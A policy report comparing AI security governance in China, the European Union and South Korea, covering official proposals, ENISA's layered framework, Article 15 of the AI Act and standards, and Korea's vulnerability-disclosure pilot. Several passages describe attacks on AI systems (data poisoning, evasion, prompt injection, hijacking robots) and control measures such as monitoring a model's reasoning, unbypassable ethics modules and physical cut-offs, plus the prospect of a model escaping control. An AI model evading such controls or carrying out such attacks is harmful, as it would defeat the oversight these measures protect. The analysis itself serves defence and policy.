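In July 2024 Wu Shizhong, an academician and former head of China's state secrets agency, told an internet security conference that research on AI safety lagged far behind work on new AI technology. According to AI Safety in China, Wu had analysed research preprints and found that safety work had become more popular since ChatGPT's release. Wu proposed that researchers study the safety of models, security against attacks and ways of incorporating ethics. Wu also wanted more work on interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its output), a wider variety of safety technologies and more safety testing.

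All three parts of Wu's proposal are subjects for research. The proposal would mainly strengthen the technical layer, and the newsletter's summary does not mention any body that would require the resulting safeguards or any plan for using the findings.

Other speakers at the conference explained why the research was needed. Wu Jiangxing, another academician, said that nobody can explain how a trained model works, which makes faults hard to locate. Lu Wei of the Cybersecurity Association of China said that the security of AI models had fallen behind their performance, according to 环球时报's *“全球蓝屏”事件发出预警* (2024).

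Chinese experts more often divide AI security by the parts of an AI system. A 2024 report by Alibaba Cloud and a state-backed think tank used four levels: training data, algorithms and models, systems and platforms, and services and applications. 光明网's *赵春江：面对人工智能背景下安全新变化，应搭建五层技术防御体系* (2026) reported that Zhao Chunjiang, an academician on a national advisory committee for AI strategy, proposed five layers of technical defence in June 2026. Zhao would protect data through privacy-preserving computation and access controls, and models through adversarial training and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Applications would check every access request, including requests from inside the network. The other two layers are detection, which includes watermarks and tracing, and the security of the cloud infrastructure that AI runs on.

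At the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi Jinping called for systems of laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Zhang Hongshi (2026), in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, quotes the passage as the basis for a set of proposals in the *People's Daily*. Xi's four-part list covers the technical and institutional layers but does not list the application of results separately.

The closest match to the three layers comes from Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin and a member of the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a state advisory body. In China Electronics News (2026), Qi recommended building security into every stage of an AI application's life, setting clear compliance limits and responsibilities, and using AI to fight AI. The first two recommendations correspond to technical and institutional safeguards.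 The third is "application" only in the sense of using AI for cyber defence. None of these advisers uses the names of the three layers, and the origin of the formula, if it has a single one, is unknown.

### Four authors and their interests

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, heads China's main civilian intelligence agency. His article on AI governance appeared in the magazine *中国网信* on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework. The extract in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) lists six risks in this order: political manipulation, cyberattacks, espionage, foreign technological monopolies, disruption to the way society is governed, and changes in warfare. The order reflects the ministry's own work. To show the scale of the problem, Chen cites the more than 500 million people in China who used AI products by June 2026. Most of the dangers he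 describes come from hostile foreigners or careless users, and few come from a model acting on its own.

Zhang is the president and party secretary of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, a regional research institute. Zhang's proposals have a wide official readership because they appeared in the party's main newspaper, but Zhang does not run a regulator. Weng Chunlu is a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025) is academic work supported by a national research grant on national security law. It is the most detailed of the four proposals, perhaps because Weng is not responsible for implementing it.

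Qi has a direct commercial interest. In March 2025 he told Global Times (*AI development calls for 'AI+ security'*, 2025) that most institutions deploy large models rather casually, and he asked for mandatory compliance rules on network and data security. Such rules would create customers for Qi An Xin. A year earlier, the company's magazine had reported Qi's proposal to the advisory body alongside the launch of QAX-GPT, a security product going on general sale. Qi An Xin (2024) also published a report on twelve threats from malicious AI during that year's political meetings, then released a package of AI security products and services. In 2023 the company won a 300 million yuan contract, the biggest overseas deal for a Chinese cybersecurity company, according to the Shanghai government's *Cybersecurity center stage at World Internet Conference* (2024).

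Qi may still be right about careless deployment, and a security company sees many failures that outsiders do not. But he offered no survey to support his claim about "most institutions", and his main example, a series of cyberattacks on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in January 2025, came from Qi An Xin's own laboratory. A regulator considering his proposal would want evidence from someone who does not sell security products.

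### What they ask of technology

Zhang and Qi both want security built into AI systems from the start. Zhang asks for better privacy protection, adversarial testing, content tracing and detection of abnormal behaviour, and wants developers to build these into software frameworks, computing infrastructure and products. Qi's 2025 proposal covers data, users' devices and the interfaces between programs, and seeks to protect them against insiders as well as outside attackers.

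In 2026, Qi described more specifically how an attacker could take control of a robot. Poisoned data could corrupt its decisions, and a flaw in its software, hardware or cloud service could make it move dangerously. Somebody nearby could also hijack its signal or install a program. An engineer could test each of these routes, although Qi recommended the kind of penetration testing that his company provides. Neither he nor Zhang sets a passing standard, such as the share of attacks that a system must withstand.

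Weng begins with the possibility of an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. He argues that ordinary risk management covers only two stages, in which officials decide whether to intervene as a danger develops and then choose measures against the expected harm. In his view, this leaves out the system that creates the risk and the consequences that continue after the accident. He therefore proposes four stages: the source of the risk, its development, the harm, and the later effects, including those on future generations.

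Weng believes two features of AI make the additional stages necessary. People often cannot follow how a system reaches a decision, so they have trouble assigning responsibility afterwards. Automated systems can also perceive, decide and act within a tenth of a second, too fast for a person to step in. Because punishment cannot undo a catastrophe, he wants safeguards that work before anyone knows what has gone wrong.

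These include continuous monitoring of a model's internal reasoning, an ethics module that the model cannot bypass, and a physical cut-off that works independently of the software. City management systems would keep a simple offline version to keep water and electricity running if the main system failed. Developers would also have to prepare at least three backup methods for each point of risk, each based on a different technology. This requirement is one of his best because it guards against shared weaknesses.

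Other items are much less realistic. Current safeguards are not reliable enough to provide an ethics module that no model can bypass. A physical cut-off suits a factory machine, but it cannot stop copies of a model already running elsewhere.

Chen's main technical request is for China to develop its own technology. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026), he wants more research on basic AI theory, chips, development frameworks and application software, as well as shared pools of data and a national computing network. These investments could protect China from a foreign supplier that cuts off access or installs a backdoor. They would not protect against a model's own behaviour, since a model can leak data or follow a malicious instruction as easily on a Chinese chip as on an American one.

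### Who would make the rules, and who would check

Zhang gives the clearest division of responsibility. Government departments would write strategies and standards and coordinate with one another. Companies would be mainly responsible for safety and would build assessments into development and operations. Industry associations would produce guides and manuals. Zhang also wants responsibilities assigned to particular posts. An inspector could check this by asking a company who approves a release and who can shut the system down.

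Zhang proposes safety assessments, testing, continuous monitoring and market-entry controls for high-risk applications, with lighter measures for low-risk ones. A "negative list" would set out what is forbidden. But the article does not define high risk, name the ministry that would write the list, set a date or specify a penalty. Three government bodies jointly issued the May 2026 opinions on agents, so a call for "cross-departmental" supervision leaves unclear which of them would act if a company failed an assessment.

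Chen proposes a platform for supervising AI security, better monitoring and warning, and stronger legal protections. Lianhe Zaobao's account does not specify who would run the platform or what it would collect. Its operators would need a rule requiring companies to report accidents if they were to gather such reports, and access to models if they were to test them. Without either, they would have to rely on public information and whatever companies chose to tell them.

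Qi's request for mandatory compliance rules is stronger in form because companies could not decline to follow them. He also asked for a mechanism for handling incidents quickly. TC260's voluntary emergency response guidance, published later in 2025, met part of that request, but there is no evidence that Qi's proposal led to it.

Weng's proposals go furthest, starting with a list that matches an AI system's capabilities to its risks and determines its obligations. Models that can write code independently would be classed as high-risk and undergo a monthly "cognitive audit". Companies would pay a deposit for robots that can act physically, in proportion to the greatest damage the robot could do. Development teams would be liable for life for extreme failures. If an extreme risk were discovered in one region, certain functions of similar systems could be frozen worldwide until those systems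 had passed a safety assessment.

Weng's capability list shows that precise rules can quickly become outdated, because almost every leading general-purpose model can now write code. His criterion would put nearly all of them in the same class and no longer distinguish the most dangerous. Lifetime liability would give developers a strong reason to be careful, but it is hard to apply when a user has removed the safeguards from an open model. The worldwide freeze would need an international authority that does not exist. Weng concedes that some of his ideas may sound like science fiction, including one for a group of people who live entirely apart from AI so that it cannot learn how they think.

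### From proposals to deployments

Zhao's proposal comes closest to covering the application of results. In addition to the five technical layers, Zhao recommended trying out protective measures in fields such as medicine, finance and government services, checking whether they work, and then extending them to the rest of each industry. A hospital could, for example, count the successful attempts to extract patient data before and after it introduced new access controls. If the controls made no difference, other hospitals could avoid spending money on them.

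The proposal leaves out who would choose the hospitals, what would count as success and whether anyone would publish a failure. These details matter because officials often use demonstration projects to promote a policy they have already chosen, and a trial that cannot fail provides no evidence of whether the safeguard works.

In Weng's examples of safeguards, a medical chatbot would have to pass a case to a doctor after a certain number of answers, and a surgical robot would need several emergency plans before each operation. Developers would have independent testers compare their backup methods and would deploy the combination that tested best. Zhang asks for audit records and human backup for high-risk systems, and says safety requirements should also cover a system's retirement.

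Chen would turn monitoring results into regular guidance for companies and government departments. He writes that some Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign AI products, and that popular open-source agents can let outsiders take control of a device. Guidance could change how people use these tools. For example, a ministry could apply the results by banning such an agent from its computers after reading the guidance.

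Qi wants companies to examine their network and data security regularly and to use AI for defence. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, argued in 2024 that AI could help make up for China's shortage of more than a million cybersecurity specialists. He too was promoting a product, since 360 trains security models. Qi An Xin said its system assessed security alerts more than 60 times as efficiently as people, with nearly half as many false alarms. Even if those figures hold in other organisations, they measure how well AI protects computer networks, not whether a company's own AI agents are secure.

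### Falling behind as a security risk

Some advisers worry more that China will lack the technology to defend itself. Chen has made the strongest official version of this argument. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that in September 2025 he said the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity was foreign attempts to suppress the country's cyber technology industry and block its international cooperation. His 2026 article lists foreign monopolies among the six main risks of AI and criticises export controls, trade blacklists and closed models. He also argues that the side with better algorithms for finding and striking targets will gain the initiative in war. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reported a similar warning from Chen in April.

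The argument's premise is that only advanced AI can defend against advanced AI. Chen cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that cyberattacks are becoming automated. If foreign attackers have such models and Chinese defenders do not, the attackers may find flaws in Chinese power grids or banks before anyone can repair them. Foreign restrictions on chips and software would then be a security threat as well as an economic one. Qi An Xin made a narrower case in 2024, urging organisations to use AI in defence to avoid losing the race with attackers.

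Chen's argument is convincing for cyber defence, where the speed of finding and repairing flaws matters, but it does not show that falling behind is worse than every other AI risk. Chen does not quite claim that it is. His 2025 ranking covered only external risks to cybersecurity, and in his 2026 article he calls for supervision as well as faster development. A more capable Chinese model would also be more valuable to thieves and could do more damage if it escaped control. Spending on chips need not take anything away from safety, but speed and safety conflict when a model is ready for release and a thorough test would take another month. None of Chen's reported measures establishes whether release or testing should come first.

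Some leading Chinese scientists focus more on the dangers of the technology itself. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, said in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated". Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, has suggested allocating 10% of AI research and development to safety and security, according to Concordia AI. This share would be easy to check if companies had to publish their spending and used a common definition of safety work. Without one, a company could count ordinary bug fixes towards the 10%.

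In April 2026 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined foreign scientists in London to discuss attacks carried out with AI. Their statement warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The scientists mainly called for countries to work together against a shared threat. Chen fears much the same attacks but gives more attention to foreign hostility and technological independence.

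Dong Ting of Tsinghua takes a position between the two. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that terms such as "safety case" and "responsible scaling" have also become tools of industrial policy that protect certain companies and make export controls look respectable. Dong nevertheless calls the pursuit of AI safety legitimate and says that frontier models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks. On this view, a safety concern may be justified even when a foreign government uses it to exclude Chinese companies, a distinction that the argument about falling behind often misses.

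### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several of the scientists who warn about extreme risks now have a shared platform, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Its Chinese name translates as "China AI development and safety research network", which describes its structure better than the English name. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry.

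The association's links to government are mostly personal. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to senior officials. Xue Lan, one of the association's leading figures, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired the advisory body that published AI ethics norms in 2021, which included a call to keep AI under human control. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is closely connected to the association, although its website does not list her. Its experts' ideas can therefore reach the leadership without a formal procedure, but outsiders cannot see whether officials accepted an idea or why they rejected it.

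By bringing existing organisations together, the network also let the government avoid choosing between several groups that appeared to be competing in 2024 to become China's national institute. Shanghai set up an AI safety and governance laboratory in July, and Beijing followed in September with an institute led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. One member of the network, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had little previous connection to AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent industry's interests.

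In June 2025, CnAISDA had no domestic role. It represented China in international discussions and offered advice, but its exact relationship to the government was unclear. It did not test models itself and had no team of testers like the British institute's, and companies had no duty to cooperate with it. Some of its members do run tests, including tests of whether a model will help someone make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of this work is sometimes hard to judge.

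Singer and colleagues attribute the government's support largely to its wish to join global discussions, and note that its immediate priority was economic growth. The association's experts could therefore speak for China abroad about catastrophic risks without having a formal say over a Chinese company's next model. If Shanghai AI Laboratory found a dangerous capability in that model, it could inform the developer or contact officials, but membership of the association would not oblige either to respond.

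## The European Union's multilayer cybersecurity framework for AI

The European Union, like China, began with voluntary guidance, but it has since legislated on part of the subject. In June 2023, a year before the EU adopted its AI Act, its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023). The European Commission had asked ENISA to identify existing practices, and the framework addresses both national authorities and the organisations that build, run or audit AI systems. ENISA correctly expected the official technical standards to arrive only after the law. In early December 2026 the EU still has no harmonised standard for the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems.

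### From general to particular

ENISA's framework has three layers: general cybersecurity, practices specific to AI, and practices specific to a sector. An organisation starts with the general layer, because attackers can reach an AI system through the ordinary servers and networks it runs on. One practice in this layer is to list every asset, estimate the threats to each, and choose countermeasures by weighing their cost against the risk. Another is to evaluate the server that hosts a model against the Common Criteria, an international standard for assessing the security of computer products.

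The AI-specific layer deals with attacks on how a model learns and decides. In an evasion attack, someone makes small changes to an input so that the model gets it wrong. ENISA recommends training the model on such manipulated inputs, a method called adversarial training. One remedy for data poisoning is to remove malicious samples before training. AI models are also harder to test than ordinary software because testers do not always know the correct output in advance, so they cannot always tell whether a model has passed.

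The sector layer covers energy, health, cars and telecommunications, the sectors for which ENISA found relevant guidelines. One practice in health is to pseudonymise patient data by replacing names and other identifiers with codes. Car manufacturers can protect image recognition against altered street signs. This layer is the least detailed. Much of it lists other publications, so an energy company would have to read several more reports to find a measure it could apply.

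The little evidence ENISA had on actual attacks supports starting with the general layer. In a 2022 study of 139 people who work with machine learning in industry, most of the attacks they identified involved ordinary computer infrastructure. Only about three people (2.1%) reported evasion and about two (1.4%) reported poisoning. AI-specific attacks may well be more common now that many companies run chatbots and agents, which attackers can target with prompt injection.

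Each of ENISA's layers combines technology with rules. The general layer includes security controls as well as EU directives and certification schemes, the AI-specific layer includes adversarial training as well as the proposed AI Act, and the sector layer includes pseudonymisation as well as official guidance on medical devices. The layers differ in how narrow a setting they cover. A division into technical safeguards, institutional safeguards and application of results instead distinguishes the measure, the body that requires it and the decision it changes. ENISA's sector layer resembles the third category if "application" means securing AI in particular sectors. But an organisation could work through the whole framework without anyone checking the work or any test result changing a deployment.

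### A hospital's diagnostic system

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to look for tumours in chest scans. In the general layer, the hospital would list the server, the network that carries the scans and the staff accounts, and look for weaknesses in each. If attackers locked the server, radiologists couldn't use the system, however accurate it was. ENISA cites a cyberattack that crippled more than 400 hospitals in Puerto Rico, the United Kingdom and the United States.

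In the AI-specific layer, the developer would consider whether someone could slip mislabelled scans into the training data so that the model learns to overlook a certain kind of tumour. An attacker might also alter one patient's scan in ways a radiologist would not notice. The developer can clean the training data, include manipulated scans in training and then measure how often new ones still cause errors. The correct answer is easier to establish here than for a chatbot, since a biopsy can often show whether there was a tumour. Testers can still miss attacks they have not thought of.

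The sector layer adds knowledge of medical technology. Attackers can get in through a connected device, its communication channels, or the software and web applications around it. They mainly target old devices with unpatched flaws. The hospital can pseudonymise scans before it sends them to the developer for retraining. This limits the harm from a leak but does not reveal whether anyone has tampered with the images, so the developer still needs the AI-specific checks.

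### What national authorities were doing in 2023

ENISA also sent the national authorities responsible for cybersecurity or AI a survey of 30 questions on skills, research and testing, cooperation, infrastructure and regulation. ENISA says 14 of the questions were mandatory, but marks 19 as mandatory in its charts. The EU has 27 member states, and ten authorities replied.

Four of the ten described some guidance or good practice on AI security, and two of these had guidance on managing risks throughout an AI system's life. One country offered a self-assessment tool. Three had sandboxes or cyber ranges where companies could test products, but these were for computer systems in general. Three would handle AI incidents through their ordinary cybersecurity procedures. None reported having national auditors for AI security, a method for evaluating it, or a requirement for companies to keep their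 risk assessments up to date. One country required public bodies and medium-sized and large companies to keep a register of their AI systems and the measures taken to use them safely. ENISA concluded that readiness was low and that most authorities were waiting for the AI Act to clarify what to do.

The survey is weak evidence about the EU as a whole. Most countries are missing from it, ENISA relied on what the authorities reported, and a blank answer could mean that another ministry handled the matter. The AI Act was still a proposal, so the authorities had no AI-specific duties to enforce. But authorities that had made progress had more reason to reply, so readiness in the other countries may have been lower still.

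Later events fit ENISA's conclusion. When the EU postponed part of the AI Act in July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cited the late establishment of national authorities as one reason. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of how member states have chosen these authorities, also found delays. ENISA is still writing for national authorities. In July 2026, ENISA (2026) published a first set of recommendations for them on attacks that move at machine speed, and said it would expand the set.

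### What binding law added

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a system can be high-risk because it serves a listed purpose, such as recruitment, credit scoring or law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under product law. The hospital's system would be high-risk if medical-device law required such an assessment. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

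*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) breaks Article 15 into eight requirements. Six concern risks specific to AI, including data poisoning, model poisoning and the exploitation of model flaws. Article 15 therefore gives legal force to much of ENISA's AI-specific layer. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, is mainly responsible for compliance.

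The Act's security duties for the most capable general-purpose models address a different danger. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between protecting a model from theft or copying, which the Code of Practice for these models covers, and making a finished system resist manipulation, the aim of Article 15. If the diagnostic system used a frontier model, the model's developer would have to guard its weights, while the provider of the diagnostic system would have to deal with manipulated scans. Neither duty can replace the other, because either attack can happen on its own.

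### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left those for general-purpose models in place, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The table gives the main dates.

| Date | What applies from then | Position in December 2026 |
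|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring | In application |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including security for the most capable | In application; the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes | In application |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | In application |
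| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 and related duties for listed uses, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

A frontier developer therefore already has binding security duties, while the provider of the hospital's system has none under Article 15 until August 2028, and possibly none after that. If the provider lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes separate treatment for systems intended for public authorities, which could matter to public hospitals. The exemption spares companies from redesigning existing products, but it also gives them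 a reason to put a system on the market before the deadline and then leave it unchanged. This is bad for security because attackers already prefer old medical devices.

The Omnibus also brings the AI Act closer to ENISA's idea of building sector rules on general ones. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that it can limit overlapping duties. Under certain conditions, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital components, will count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This would not apply to the diagnostic system, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

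### How secure is "appropriate"?

In a hypothetical test, manipulated scans cause the diagnostic system to make errors in 4% of attempts. Article 15 does not specify whether 4% is low enough, which attacks the developer should have tried, or how much knowledge of the model the developer should assume an attacker has. Two competent assessors could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and the article would provide no way to determine which was right.

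Researchers have made this complaint in detail. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the definition of robustness and the provisions on it are not specific enough, and that nobody knows how detailed the standards will be. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 15 into a list of questions for companies, such as which technical measures guarantee that accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity stay at appropriate levels. A company could learn from this list what to document, but not what level to reach. Legal scholars cited in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) add that the Act leaves open whether organisational measures are mandatory. Staff training or a procedure for approving changes to a model might be a legal duty or only good practice.

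The AI Act is general on purpose, because the same article has to cover a recruitment tool and a tumour detector, and no single error rate would suit both. Legislators therefore set the goal and leave the method to standards bodies. Sandra Feliciano, who chairs a standards group for the Cyber Resilience Act, says in Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) that this law also lays down what manufacturers need to achieve but "does not tell you how". A company that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, so a regulator treats its product as lawful unless someone shows otherwise. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives no such presumption. When the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said the aim was to have the standards and guidelines ready before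 the duties applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

This is a good defence of the wording, but it depends on specific standards being published. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, announced in October 2026, covers quality management. A draft standard, prEN 18282, is meant to support the Act's paragraph on cybersecurity, Article 15(5). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC held a public enquiry on the draft from May to July 2026.

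CEN and CENELEC's draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), would settle several of the questions about the scans. It has sections on choosing relevant attacks, deciding what to assume about an attacker's knowledge, and testing for poisoning, manipulated inputs and leaks. It also sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each main type of attack. Organisational controls appear in an annex of recommendations, which suggests that they are not meant to be mandatory.

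The draft is less certain to settle the 4%. According to the scope published in *Artificial intelligence* (2026) by DIN, the German standards body, it is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a given goal. Yet the section on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, so companies may still have to choose and defend their own thresholds. Threats to generative AI get about a page, compared with two or more for each of the older types of attack. The draft also leaves out conventional cybersecurity and is not specific to any sector. It therefore corresponds only to ENISA's AI-specific layer, and the hospital's server and medical equipment would need other standards.

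ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published a broader baseline standard for AI security in January 2026, with 13 principles that cover a system from design to end of life, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). Developers can use it now, but it does not give a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

To publish delayed AI standards sooner, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on those that did well in the public enquiry and to deal with the comments in the next version. A flaw raised during the enquiry could therefore remain in the first published text. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are developed. Openness matters because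 a harmonised standard can largely determine what a legal duty means in practice, even though no parliament votes on it.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes in the Omnibus more cosmetic than real and argues that they only give Brussels more time. That time is useful if standards bodies finish their work, but the Omnibus does not guarantee that they will. Under the Omnibus, the Commission is to have supporting measures ready "in due time", while the dates for companies are fixed. If the cybersecurity standard is late again, Article 15 will apply without it, and providers, national authorities and eventually courts will have to decide what "appropriate" means.

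Even a standard published on time would need frequent revision. Polemi and Praça warned in 2023 that assessments against fixed requirements can quickly become outdated, and recommended reassessing AI systems throughout their life cycles. For example, passing a test on manipulated scans would be weak evidence of security once attackers had found a better way to manipulate them.

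## South Korea's AI action plan and security programme

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026. Neighbouring Japan relied mainly on guidelines at the time, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems half a year later. The Act also made the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), which coordinates the country's AI policy, a statutory body. The committee started work in September 2025 and reports directly to President Lee Jae-myung, according to *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished* (2026), an article in the Korean business daily 머니투데이.

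On 25 February 2026 the committee approved an action plan that runs to 2028. 이 of the news agency Newspim describes it as the statutory plan under Article 6 of the Act, which makes it the reference point for AI policy across the government.

### Ninety-nine tasks

The plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), contains 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations. Ministries are supposed to carry out these recommendations, even though the name suggests they are optional. Each is assigned to a ministry and usually has a deadline. The science ministry is responsible for 121, and the National Intelligence Service (NIS), which protects government networks, for 10. About 82% of the recommendations are due by the end of 2026.

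The plan's three pillars concern innovation, the spread of AI through the economy, and AI's benefits to society, rather than the three layers used in this report. Its main security tasks, numbers 9 to 11, are in the chapter that also covers graphics chips and data centres. The table sorts the most important parts of those tasks into the three layers.

| Layer | What the plan asks for | Who | Due |
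|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | A Korean language model for analysing cyber threats, linked to systems that detect unusual activity in government networks | Science ministry with the NIS | Plan by June 2026 |
| Technical | Measures against malfunctions, misuse of permissions and data leaks by AI agents and robots | Science ministry, privacy regulator | Plan by December 2026 |
| Technical | A red-teaming system and a permanent site for practice attacks, for the public sector | NIS | June 2027 |
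| Institutional | Checks on a company's exposed systems as part of its security certificate | Science ministry, privacy regulator | June 2026 |
| Institutional | A privately led centre for sharing information on AI threats | Science ministry | December 2026 |
| Institutional | Legal changes to allow vulnerability disclosure | Science ministry, NIS | During 2027 |
| Application | A disclosure pilot, with the results feeding into those legal changes | Science ministry, NIS | December 2026 |

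The application layer contains little. The threat-analysis model would count if "application" includes using AI for defence, but only the pilot clearly links a finding to a later decision.

The recommendations are much clearer than TC260's framework in China about who must act and by when, but less clear about what counts as success. Many call for a ministry to draw up a plan, so the science ministry could meet its deadline on AI agents by publishing a document without making any agent safer. The recommendation on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats names the NIS and five partner bodies, but calls only for technology development and international cooperation, with no date. None of the three tasks includes a penalty for a ministry that misses a deadline.

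### Yearly checks and later penalties

Vulnerability disclosure is the most developed of the security tasks. It means that an organisation lets outside researchers look for flaws in its systems, repairs what they find and then publishes the details. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026) sets out how South Korea would introduce this. The committee approved the roadmap on the same day as the action plan.

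The roadmap begins with the failures of the present system. Reported breaches rose from 1,887 in 2024 to 2,383 in 2025, and the victims included two mobile operators, the online retailer Coupang and the government's administrative network. Larger online companies must hold a security certificate, which involves a yearly assessment against an 80-item checklist. KT, LG Uplus and Coupang all had the certificate and still suffered incidents. A checklist can confirm that a company has a procedure for installing updates, but an attacker can still get in through a single server that the company forgot to update.

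After a leak of personal data, the privacy regulator can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover. This gives companies a reason to invest in security, but also to keep quiet about attacks. According to the action plan, companies underreport attacks largely because of the business risk, including fines of up to 100 billion won and damage to their image.

South Korea already rewards people who report security flaws, but only in products such as software. Under Article 48 of the law on information networks, entering someone else's network counts as intrusion, even if the aim is to help. In 2025 the reward scheme received 2,525 reports and paid for 781. Companies had no duty to fix the reported flaws, and only three were made public, down from 71 in 2020.

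### What researchers could do, and who would protect them

Under the roadmap, each organisation would publish a policy stating which systems researchers may examine and how to report a flaw. Researchers could then look for flaws at any time within those limits. The organisation would have to fix a confirmed flaw, perhaps within 90 days of the report, and then disclose it publicly. Companies and researchers could both remain anonymous.

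The committee wants to exempt researchers from criminal, civil and administrative penalties for entering a network under such a policy, or for accidentally seeing personal data while doing so. Until the law changes, they would work only by agreement with the organisation and without infringing the rights of others. The roadmap cites the US Department of Defense's rules as an example of sensible limits. Under those rules, researchers may test only as far as necessary to prove that a flaw exists, must never take data out, and must delete and report any restricted information they find.

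The roadmap's other example is Microsoft, which promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its policy in good faith. This promise does not bind third parties. If a researcher testing one company's website reaches a supplier's server, the supplier can still go to court, and only legislation can remove that risk.

Companies that take part would earn extra points towards security certification and preference in public procurement. The privacy regulator would count participation as a reason to reduce a fine after a leak. Public bodies would gain credit in their annual evaluations, and researchers would receive larger rewards. The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) would receive and sort reports for small organisations and help them with repairs. The reduced fine may be the most persuasive incentive, but the rule needs careful wording, because a company could publish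 a disclosure policy and then ignore most of the reports.

The roadmap has three stages. In 2026, the science ministry would run pilots with companies and the NIS would run pilots with public bodies. By 2027, they would write guidelines and bring in more volunteers. Legislation would then require public bodies to take part but only encourage companies to do so. The roadmap's only timing for the legislation is "as soon as possible", although the action plan calls for the legal changes to go ahead during 2027.

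### What the pilot found

The science ministry had planned to begin the first stage in the second half of 2026 but moved the start to the first half, according to ZDNet Korea's *과기정통부, 일정 앞당겨 CVD 상반기 시범 실시* (2026). At that time it expected five organisations to take part, but fifteen joined, including LG Uplus, the games company Nexon, Samsung Life and the state electricity company.

This exercise used live systems, unlike earlier ones, which had used products or temporary networks. 머니투데이 reported that Nexon opened its payment system and the websites of several popular games. Any Korean citizen aged 19 or over could apply, but had to complete ethics training and promise to follow each organisation's rules. 머니투데이 added that researchers could use AI to search for flaws, because the organisers wanted to practise defending against the kind of constant automated attack that Claude Mythos had made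 more likely.

The organisers published the results on 23 November. According to 이 (2026) in the Financial News article *화이트해커 698명이 기업·공공기관 보안 취약점 202건 찾아냈다*, 698 researchers submitted 1,343 reports. The organisations confirmed and fixed 202 flaws, and the government said the searches caused no service failures.

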